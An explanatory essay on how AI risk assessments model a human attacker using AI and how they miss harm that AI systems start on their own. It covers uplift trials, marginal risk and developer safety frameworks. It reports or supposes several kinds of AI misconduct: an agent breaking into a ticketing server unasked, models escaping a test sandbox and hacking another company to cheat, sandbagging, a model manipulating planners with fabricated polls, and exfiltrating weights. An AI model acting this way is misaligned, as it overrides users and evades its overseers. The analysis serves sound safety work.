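# Human-attacker threat models and harm initiated by AI systems

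## The human attacker as a model for AI risk

The human-attacker template is a way of assessing risk from AI systems that treats a malicious person as the actor and the AI system as the tool. Developers and governments rely on it to decide which of a model's abilities are dangerous, who should be denied access to them, and how much protection is enough. It leaves out AI-initiated harm, which is harm from an action that neither the people an AI system serves nor an outside adversary directed it to take.

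Two hypothetical break-ins at a cinema's ticketing server differ in whether a person intended them. In the first, a criminal who resells tickets tells an AI system to break into the server and reassign two sold seats at a premiere to him. The system finds a flaw in the server's software, writes code that exploits it, and moves the seats to his account. In the second, a film fan asks an AI system to book two seats for the same premiere. No seats are left, so the system finds the same flaw, writes much the same code, and moves two sold seats to the fan's account. The fan did not intend this and learns of it only when the cinema complains. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind blog post, uses a similar booking errand to illustrate an AI system whose goal differs from what people intended.

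Both AI systems here are agents, which carry out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending requests to a server, whereas a chatbot only replies. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that instructs it and on whose behalf it acts, so the principal is the reseller in one story and the fan in the other. The reseller's break-in is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and pursues with the help of an AI system. The break-in on the fan's behalf is a case of misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

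*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model that faithfully helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could avoid this in principle.

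A security analyst would describe either break-in with a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what resources and to what effect. The two models would be nearly the same except for the threat actor, the party treated as the source of the attack. In the reseller's break-in, the threat actor is the reseller. In the fan's, it is hard to say who or what the threat actor is. In the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *threat actor* entry has one definition limited to an individual or a group and another loose enough to cover any source of risk. NIST's *threat source* entry covers both the deliberate exploitation of a vulnerability and situations that trigger one by accident. The booking agent doesn't fit either category well, because it exploited the flaw step by step but nobody wanted to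 harm the cinema. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in October 2026 three US agencies named significant uninstructed actions of this sort "control incidents", with the AI system as the source of the incident and not its target.

The technician who patches the cinema's server can ignore this difference, since the flaw is the same in both cases, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the next break-in. A system that refuses criminal requests would have stopped the reseller but not the fan, whose request was innocent.

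### Capability and intent

Security studies has an old rule for deciding who belongs in a threat model: a threat needs both capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the rule to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote it as a quasi-formula:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. A friendly neighbour with a huge army is no threat, and neither is a sworn enemy with no means of attack. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat instead disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, because the intent was gone.

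Both factors are estimates, and intent is usually harder to estimate. An analyst can count a government's tanks but has to infer what it means to do with them, and can get this badly wrong. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries, suggests that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if British decision-makers had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s.

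Singer had states in mind. The attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks turned analysts' attention to attackers without a state. Al-Qaeda had no capital city for a nuclear deterrent to threaten, and nobody doubted its intent. The open question was whether a small group, or one person, could get hold of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had already made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Analysts who reason this way treat anything that makes such weapons easier for amateurs to build as a danger in itself, because they assume that somebody already has the intent. The same concern about amateurs appears in US policy on AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, repeats a definition from a 2023 presidential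 order that covers models able to substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use such weapons.

### The five assumptions

The human-attacker template describes this attacker equipped with an AI system, and it rests on five assumptions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute comes close to stating most of them explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's safety strategy, relies on them in discussing misuse.

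1. A person forms the harmful aim. The U.S. AI Safety Institute has developers build "threat profiles", each of which names the actors who may misuse the model, and then weigh those actors' motives and willingness to do harm. The definition from the presidential order also lists the evasion of human control among dangerous abilities, but the guidelines themselves deal only with deliberate misuse and leave accidental harms aside.

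2. The AI system is a means. An attack is a chain of tasks, and a model helps with some of them. Harm to public safety often also takes physical infrastructure, a way to distribute the weapon, or complicated dealings in the physical world, and the attacker has to supply these.

3. The baseline for danger is what people can already do without the system. Assessors look for the marginal risk, which is the risk with a given AI system in the world minus the risk without it. Shah and colleagues set their capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards) on the same footing: a model crosses one when access to it would significantly improve an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Experiments on this question measure "uplift", the gain in a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

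4. Attackers are separate individuals or groups, whom others can count and deter. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there may be. Shah and colleagues credit police, armies, laws and social norms with preventing most deliberate severe harm, partly by making it impossible, as when officers intercept an attack, and partly by making it unappealing, since most people do not want to go to prison.

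5. Safeguards stand between the user and the system. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use for signs of an attack, and reserve risky abilities for vetted customers. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has the weights can often strip out the refusals with a little further training.

Singer's formula shows how these fit together, with the caveat that he was writing about how governments see one another and not about software. Write C(p) for what a person p can do alone, C(p + AI) for what the same person can do with the AI system, and I(p) for the person's intent. The system raises the threat from C(p) × I(p) to C(p + AI) × I(p), an increase of

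[C(p + AI) − C(p)] × I(p).

Under assumption 3, developers should measure the term in brackets. They can hardly observe I(p) in advance, so they assume that some malicious people exist and test how much the model would help them. An AI system also has some capability of its own, C(AI), but assumption 1 sets its intent to zero, so its threat is zero however capable it becomes.

Singer's formula does not fit the booking agent well. The agent did not aim to hurt the cinema, so its intent to harm seems to be zero, yet it still broke in. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece about tests in which agents overstepped their tasks, describes this pattern as an approved objective and an unapproved route. The formula does not account for harmless aims that an agent pursues by harmful means.

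### Google DeepMind's division of risks

Shah and colleagues put such cases in a separate category. They sort risks by which party, if any, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

Two further categories have no adversary. One is mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. The other is structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues set both aside. They expect ordinary safety engineering to keep mistakes from becoming catastrophes, partly because defences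 that can withstand an adversary should also withstand mistakes. They think structural risks need norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply.

Sorting AI risks by adversary is useful because different adversaries call for different countermeasures. The strategy against misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous abilities. To counter misalignment, developers try to train the system to pursue the goals they intend. In case the training fails, they also limit its access and monitor it closely, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. Some methods work against both. A "red team" of friendly attackers can test defences against misuse by playing the malicious user, and can test defences against a misaligned model by prompting or retraining the model to attempt harm and watching how far it gets.

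Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly when they apply it to harm caused by software. An AI system causes harm knowingly, in their sense, if the harmful output has an "intrinsic" reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if it is a factor that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. So if the booking agent's internal activity registers that the two seats belong to other people, and the agent takes them anyway, that is misalignment. If the agent had booked the seats because the ticketing server wrongly listed them as free, the harm would have been a mistake.

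On this account, misalignment is a property of the AI system, which one can assess by examining the model, while misuse also depends on who has access and in what setting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps. One overlap is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. This reverses the roles in the human-attacker model, since the AI system has the aim and the person is the means. Safeguards against criminals are still worth having in this case because a criminal is still involved.

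### Why the template suited systems that only answered questions

A chatbot outputs text, which normally can't hurt anyone unless a person reads it, decides to act on it, and finds whatever else the act requires. That person has their own aims, so it made sense to look for harmful intent in them. Bad advice could still do damage, but the person who received it had a chance to notice the problem. The evidence also supported this focus on people. When Shah and colleagues surveyed misuse in April 2025, most of the publicly known cases involved people manipulating information, for instance with deepfakes that flattered a political candidate or scam calls in another person's voice.

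There was also a good argument that developers lost little by ignoring what an AI system might do on its own. A system that can carry out a whole attack alone could surely give a person substantial help with it, so a system that can't give that help can't carry out the attack alone either. One set of capability tests could therefore show that a model posed neither risk. Shah and colleagues accepted this type of argument for the models of early 2025, which they judged could not have caused severe harm even if the models had been trying to. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was describing existing models as too passive at about that time.

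Even so, a system that only produces text was never quite the inert tool of assumption 2, because text can persuade. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that helps plan a new city and has come to favour a layout that most people would dislike. It persuades the planners to adopt the layout, fabricates polls showing public support, and hides the complaints. Human officials carry out every physical step, but the aim came from the AI system. The case was hypothetical and the systems then available had limited abilities, so it was reasonable to give it less weight than the fraudsters who were already at work.

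The argument from inability came with a warning that it might soon stop applying. Agents that run code and use the internet do not need a person to carry out each step. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a security company executive, reports that by October four developers had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of the harm to humanity at large that Shah and colleagues mean by "severe". But it began inside a developer's own test, where there was no hostile user for a safeguard to block.

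## What uplift measures and why it needs a person

Uplift studies address only capability, one of the two factors in Singer's formula. An experiment can't directly observe the term in brackets, C(p + AI) − C(p), so researchers replace capability with the person's chance of success at a particular task.

Let p(H) be the chance that a person succeeds with existing tools, such as a search engine, textbooks and ordinary software. Let p(H+A) be the chance that the same person succeeds with those tools and an AI system. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

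D = p(H+A) − p(H)

U = p(H+A) / p(H)

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the standard measure. A ratio of 1 means that the system adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the system as without it. They like the ratio because it has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways.

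Both measures depend heavily on who the person is. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Attacker | p(H) | p(H+A) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Expert | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Funded group | 80% | 88% | 8 points | 1.1 |

The novice has the highest ratio, but the expert has the largest difference. The funded group's ratio could never exceed 1.25, because it already succeeds 80% of the time. The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 novices, ten experts and one funded group each made one attempt, the AI system would add about 30 successes among the novices, two among the experts and less than 0.1 for the group. So two developers, one worried about novices and the other about states, can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

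The ratio also breaks down when p(H) is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a novice who knows nothing about gene synthesis and asks a model for step-by-step instructions for making a virus. They set the ratio to infinity and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The flag is a reasonable alarm, but the ratio is infinite whether the novice's chance of success rises from zero to 1% or to 90%, so only the difference between the two probabilities shows how large the increase is.

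Organisations disagree on how broadly to use the word "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the word much as the institute does but gives no methodological definition.

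### How an uplift trial works

The best uplift studies are designed like medical trials. Researchers give the AI system to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The trial tested large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

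Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they choose stand-ins. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. For the chemical scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. These rules determine whose chance of success p(H) represents.

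To estimate p(H), the researchers need a control group with the tools an attacker would have anyway. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise at MIT that lacked one. Students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to build them. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same material with Google, so Goldstein and Sastry think it was too early to draw any conclusion about the risk. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign 76 participants to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The first group's devices and network blocked LLMs. The second group used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous material.

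The task has to be a substitute as well, since no ethical researcher would ask volunteers to make a weapon. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Gupta and colleagues asked for written attack plans instead of laboratory work. They gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and motives, and specified the weapon and target.

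The researchers also fix the endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. In the Amazon study, experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing who had used the model. The study also distinguished "generative" uplift, the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, the gain from using it to improve a plan written without it.

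The last step, from volunteers to real attackers, relies more on judgement than on data. Hong and colleagues' participants were paid, worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to acquire materials or hide from the police. They also never joined the separate tasks into one continuous project. All this made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, while some attackers would have more time and accomplices. The trial also did not measure how many people want to make a virus or would try.

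### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The LLM group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a ratio of 0.79, but one more success in that group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

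Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that LLMs made no difference.

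Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the LLM group than in the internet group. These are far from 21 independent confirmations, because the same people account for many of the steps.

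I take the result to mean that novices using mid-2025 models probably get a modest benefit, possibly get none, and are unlikely to get a very large one. Both intervals exclude a ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. They also want trials large enough to detect such an effect 95% of the time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes almost the opposite view.

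*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on volunteers who followed a trial protocol and concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and abandon formal hypothesis tests. The step-by-step records in Hong and colleagues' trial show the value of description, since counting only the participants who finished would have missed most of the apparent benefit. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs an upper limit on the effect, which description alone doesn't provide.

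The participants' behaviour helps explain the small benefit. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot these errors. Two-fifths of the LLM group never gave a model an image to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and users' skill with them keep improving. By October 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old.

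Measured uplift can vary with the task, even when the participants are still novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices with LLMs of about the same generation were roughly four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. It is much easier to help someone answer questions than grow cells. The quality of a model's output is also an unreliable guide to uplift. In the Amazon study, expert-level instructions appeared across the weapon types, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons.

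### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns what a person can do, but the risk to society also depends on how well others can defend themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes marginal risk as a way to account for both. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

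Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. In the fourth step, the analyst presents evidence that the model adds to the risk. An uplift trial would fit here. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete.

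Marginal risk can be low even when uplift is high, because marginal risk also takes defences into account. A model may help a scammer write far more convincing emails, but if spam filters catch them as often as before, few additional people lose money. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the open models of early 2024 posed a low marginal risk for finding software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since open models let non-experts produce such images much more easily than Photoshop does and good defences are hard to find.

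The comparison with existing tools was a sound reply to critics of open models, who commonly argued at the time that the models could output accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues answered that the same information was available on the internet. Withholding a model that repeats a fact from Wikipedia does not keep that fact from anyone. Gupta and colleagues recount an experiment that also gave this reply some support. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without an LLM and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, though the models dated from the summer of 2023.

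Showing that the information is public does not rule out uplift, because people with access to the same facts can differ greatly in their ability to use them. A model might help by collecting scattered facts, explaining them and finding the mistake in a failed experiment. But if the information is public, the critic has to show that people accomplish more with the model, which a trial can test.

Calculating marginal risk does not require a malicious person, since an analyst could compare the number of accidents with and without a system. Kapoor and colleagues assume one because they restrict their analysis to intentional misuse. They explicitly leave aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

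### The attacker behind each test

Developers can't run a trial with 153 volunteers for every new model. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang describes three methods developers use to assess misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human trials. Each method assumes a different attacker, though often nobody has deliberately chosen which one.

In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out tasks with no person involved. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, written by PhD-level virologists. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But the ability they measure only helps an attacker who could ask similar questions and use the answers, and that attacker is close to being an expert. Hong and colleagues point out that people nevertheless read the scores as predictions about novices. Automated tests may also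 underestimate what a well-funded attacker would get if they limit how much text the model can generate. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text.

In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker, so the assumed attacker has the specialist's skill, time and equipment. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually stop once the model produces something harmful, and that testers rarely check what the same specialist could have done with a web search. Red-teaming can therefore show that a model could help a skilled attacker, but usually not how much difference the help would make.

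A human trial measures that difference, but only for people like its participants. Hong and colleagues' results apply to novices who had eight weeks and a free laboratory, and we may learn little from them about a trained virologist.

Zhang wants developers to state their assumptions about the attacker before they test, using six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill at using, running or modifying AI models;
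- prior domain knowledge, such as training in biology, independent of what AI can provide;
- organisational capacity, from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred or more people;
- operational infrastructure, meaning the laboratories, computers and other assets already at hand;
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
- time horizon, from less than a day to more than six months.

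Two of Zhang's examples show why the details of an attacker matter. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months with a university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a group of five criminals with good AI skills and moderate funds but little knowledge of their target, who want a quick profit. They need different help from a model, though a developer might describe both as "moderately capable". The graduate already has the knowledge and would mainly benefit from help with planning, while the criminals need the model to supply the knowledge. A test of factual recall would therefore be much more informative about the danger from the criminals.

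Zhang also compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Some describe their attackers in detail, others use labels such as "low-skilled", and a few name no attacker. When developers assume different attackers, Zhang writes, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". In the notation above, they are using different values of p(H).

### Where the measure needs a person

Suppose researchers try to run an uplift trial on the booking agent that broke into the cinema's server for a film fan. They recruit film fans, give half the agent and the other half an ordinary browser, and ask everyone to get two seats for a sold-out premiere.

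A trial needs participants whose skills resemble an attacker's, but the fans do none of the hacking, so it makes no difference whether they are novices or security engineers. The control group is also uninformative. Fans with a browser see that the premiere is sold out and give up, so p(H) is zero because nobody tried to break in, whereas in Vaccaro and colleagues' example it is zero because the novice lacks the ability. If the agent breaks in even once, the ratio is infinite, which triggers the novel-capability flag although no fan has become a threat to anyone.

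The task and the endpoint also depend on a person. In a misuse trial, the researchers supply the harmful aim, as Gupta and colleagues did with their personas, and count how often participants achieve it. The fans' aim is harmless. If success means getting two seats, an agent that steals them has succeeded. To record the break-in as harm, the researchers would have to count something no participant was trying to do.

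They could still calculate the difference, D. With p(H) at zero, it equals the share of bookings in which the agent breaks in. That share is worth knowing, but it combines the agent's autonomous capability (what it can complete without human help) with its propensity (how likely it is to take such an action when able to), and it doesn't measure a gain in any person's ability. Vaccaro and colleagues do recommend testing the AI system alone, but as a check on whether participants are merely passing on the model's work. Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a system that carries out cyberattacks autonomously with human experts, which makes people the baseline rather than the attackers.

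To apply a trial's results to the real world, an assessor also needs to count the people who might want to cause harm. None of Zhang's six attributes covers motive, because the profile describes an attacker who already has one. Two of the attributes also assume that the attacker and the AI system are separate. For an AI system acting on its own, "skill at using AI models" would describe its use of itself, and it would have no "knowledge independent of AI". An assessor could still record its money, infrastructure and available time.

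## How safety frameworks treat people and AI systems as sources of harm

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The developer promises to add those safeguards before releasing or further training a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic published early versions in 2023. Zhang traces the spread of these policies across the industry to a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

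OpenAI and the European Union both address harm that an AI system starts itself, so the human-attacker template did not fully determine their policies. OpenAI has addressed such harm since December 2023. The European Union now lists loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. AI-initiated harm gets less attention in OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons, where the thresholds mostly describe a person whom the model helps and the required safeguards mostly target that person.

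### The first documents

In the United States, the presidential order of October 2023 addressed AI-initiated harm only briefly, in one clause of its definition of dangerous models. The definition covered models that could help non-experts with weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit the evasion of human control through deception. The weapons clause assumes a non-expert who wants the weapon, but the control clause does not specify who is trying to evade control. It therefore fits a deceptive model as well as a person who uses a model to deceive an overseer. As part of a definition, the clause set no level of evasion at which a developer had to act, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

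The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) repeat this definition but do not otherwise address AI-initiated harm. Because their stated subject is misuse, this omission is poor evidence that the government had overlooked such harm.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy".

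OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. The first was that a human attacker could use an autonomous model to carry out large-scale misuse and keep it going when others tried to shut it down. The second was that a model needs autonomy to copy its own weights out of the company, improve itself or acquire resources.

At the low level, a model could take single actions when explicitly told to. At the medium level, it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by completing a paid task on the freelance site Fiverr. At the high level, it could do open-ended machine-learning work on production code. A model was rated critical if it could escape despite prevailing security measures, do AI research fully autonomously, or "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction".

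In OpenAI's account of a model surviving in the wild, someone would tell the model to survive and replicate, and the model would choose how, without being given explicit approaches. The wording on escape and on AI research mentions no instruction.

OpenAI would not release a model if any of the four risks stayed above medium after mitigations, and would not develop it further if any stayed above high. To guard against critical risks, OpenAI would also need dependable evidence that the model "does not initiate 'critical'-risk-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to do so".

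That condition describes AI-initiated harm almost exactly, and it applied to weapons as much as to autonomy. If a model could carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon, OpenAI needed evidence that the model would not start doing so on its own. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the sentence stating this condition very frustrating, because OpenAI did not explain how it would tell whether a model met the condition or how sure it had to be. He thinks a model that met it would be close to safe, but that OpenAI was clearly not taking it seriously.

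Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also covered harm from both people and AI systems. A model reached the policy's ASL-3 level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. The misuse test concerns how much a model adds to the risk from human attackers. The autonomy test doesn't require an attacker, but it measures only what the model can do, not whether it would do so unprompted.

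### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the number of capability levels to two. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

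OpenAI also divided dangerous capabilities into "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards, and "Research Categories", for which it lists only potential responses. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It split up the old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list. The research list also includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards.

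Some of OpenAI's research definitions explicitly treat the AI system as the actor. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions that amount to, for example, a cyberattack "without being directed by a human". Autonomous replication covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and commits illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards by a model's propensity as well as its ability, but does not include propensity in its definition of any tracked capability.

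OpenAI had considered AI-initiated harm, but in April 2025 it gave much of it a lower status. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild was rated critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further until mitigations had reduced the risk. The listed response to autonomous replication is now to make it a tracked category.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature to justify tracking those capabilities.

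They were more likely left off the list because they are hard to measure than because they fail the novelty criterion. OpenAI wrote that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Under the novelty criterion, a harm is net new if existing tools, such as those of 2021, do not allow it at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same threat actor. An AI system that attacks on its own initiative easily meets this criterion, because no such attacker existed in 2021.

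### "Without human intervention"

Two of the Critical thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 version use the phrase "without human intervention" to describe what a model can do, which does not necessarily imply that the model has its own aims. In biology, the model can complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat once it is connected to tools and equipment. In cybersecurity, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them.

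In both cases the phrase specifies who does the work, but not who wanted it done. Somebody presumably connects the model to the laboratory equipment. A model can also reach the cyber threshold by devising and executing a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal", which implies that somebody gives it the goal. OpenAI also seems to have people in mind when it explains the danger, since it warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the cyber threshold, it paraphrased the phrase as "without a person guiding each step".

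In the two cinema break-ins, neither the ticket reseller nor the film fan guided the AI system through the steps, but only the reseller had ordered an attack. A test of the skill involved would give the same result in both cases. Capability thresholds therefore have the advantage that they can identify a model able to attack alone, whether or not a person orders the attack. They do not estimate how often a model would attack without such an order.

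OpenAI also designs its tests around a human adversary. It tries to estimate the most that an attacker could extract from a model, using the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This makes sense for misuse, because a determined attacker will try to get around the refusals. To assess AI-initiated harm, a developer also needs to know how the ordinary version behaves when nobody is pushing it towards harm. A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities, could also stay below a threshold it should have crossed.

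### Safeguards against people and against the model

OpenAI names two main sources of harm when it chooses safeguards: a malicious user, and "a misaligned model, which autonomously causes the harm". Against malicious users, it relies on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. For a misaligned model, it can try to show that the model cannot act autonomously, has sound values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need to cause harm. One of these arguments can be enough for a given route to harm.

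The required safeguards depend on which capability reaches the High threshold. A model with High biological or chemical capability needs security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. A model with High cyber capability needs the same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use by OpenAI. High self-improvement capability requires only security controls. Stein-Perlman observes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

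OpenAI treated cybersecurity differently because it was concerned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could bypass the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it, which would compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Skill at biology alone doesn't enable a model to escape a sandbox. The Hugging Face attack, which began with a sandbox escape, suggests that OpenAI was right to worry.

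Stein-Perlman qualifies his observation in two footnotes. OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High or Critical capability in any tracked category, so High biological capability could lead to misalignment safeguards too. But the requirement for cybersecurity may apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, in which case High cyber capability alone would not lead to them. He understandably calls the result confusing.

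OpenAI was less ambiguous about the Critical level, writing that its approach must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models in every category. But it had not yet specified safeguards for that level, and committed to halting further development until it had.

Stein-Perlman also objects to the evidence that OpenAI would accept. The company suggests testing a model's behaviour and reviewing how earlier models behaved. He replies that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. He adds that OpenAI does not seem to connect its research category on undermining safeguards with its section on misalignment. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because OpenAI does list requiring a safeguards case that is robust to such behaviour as a potential response. It is unclear how the company would establish this robustness.

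### Other developers and the European code

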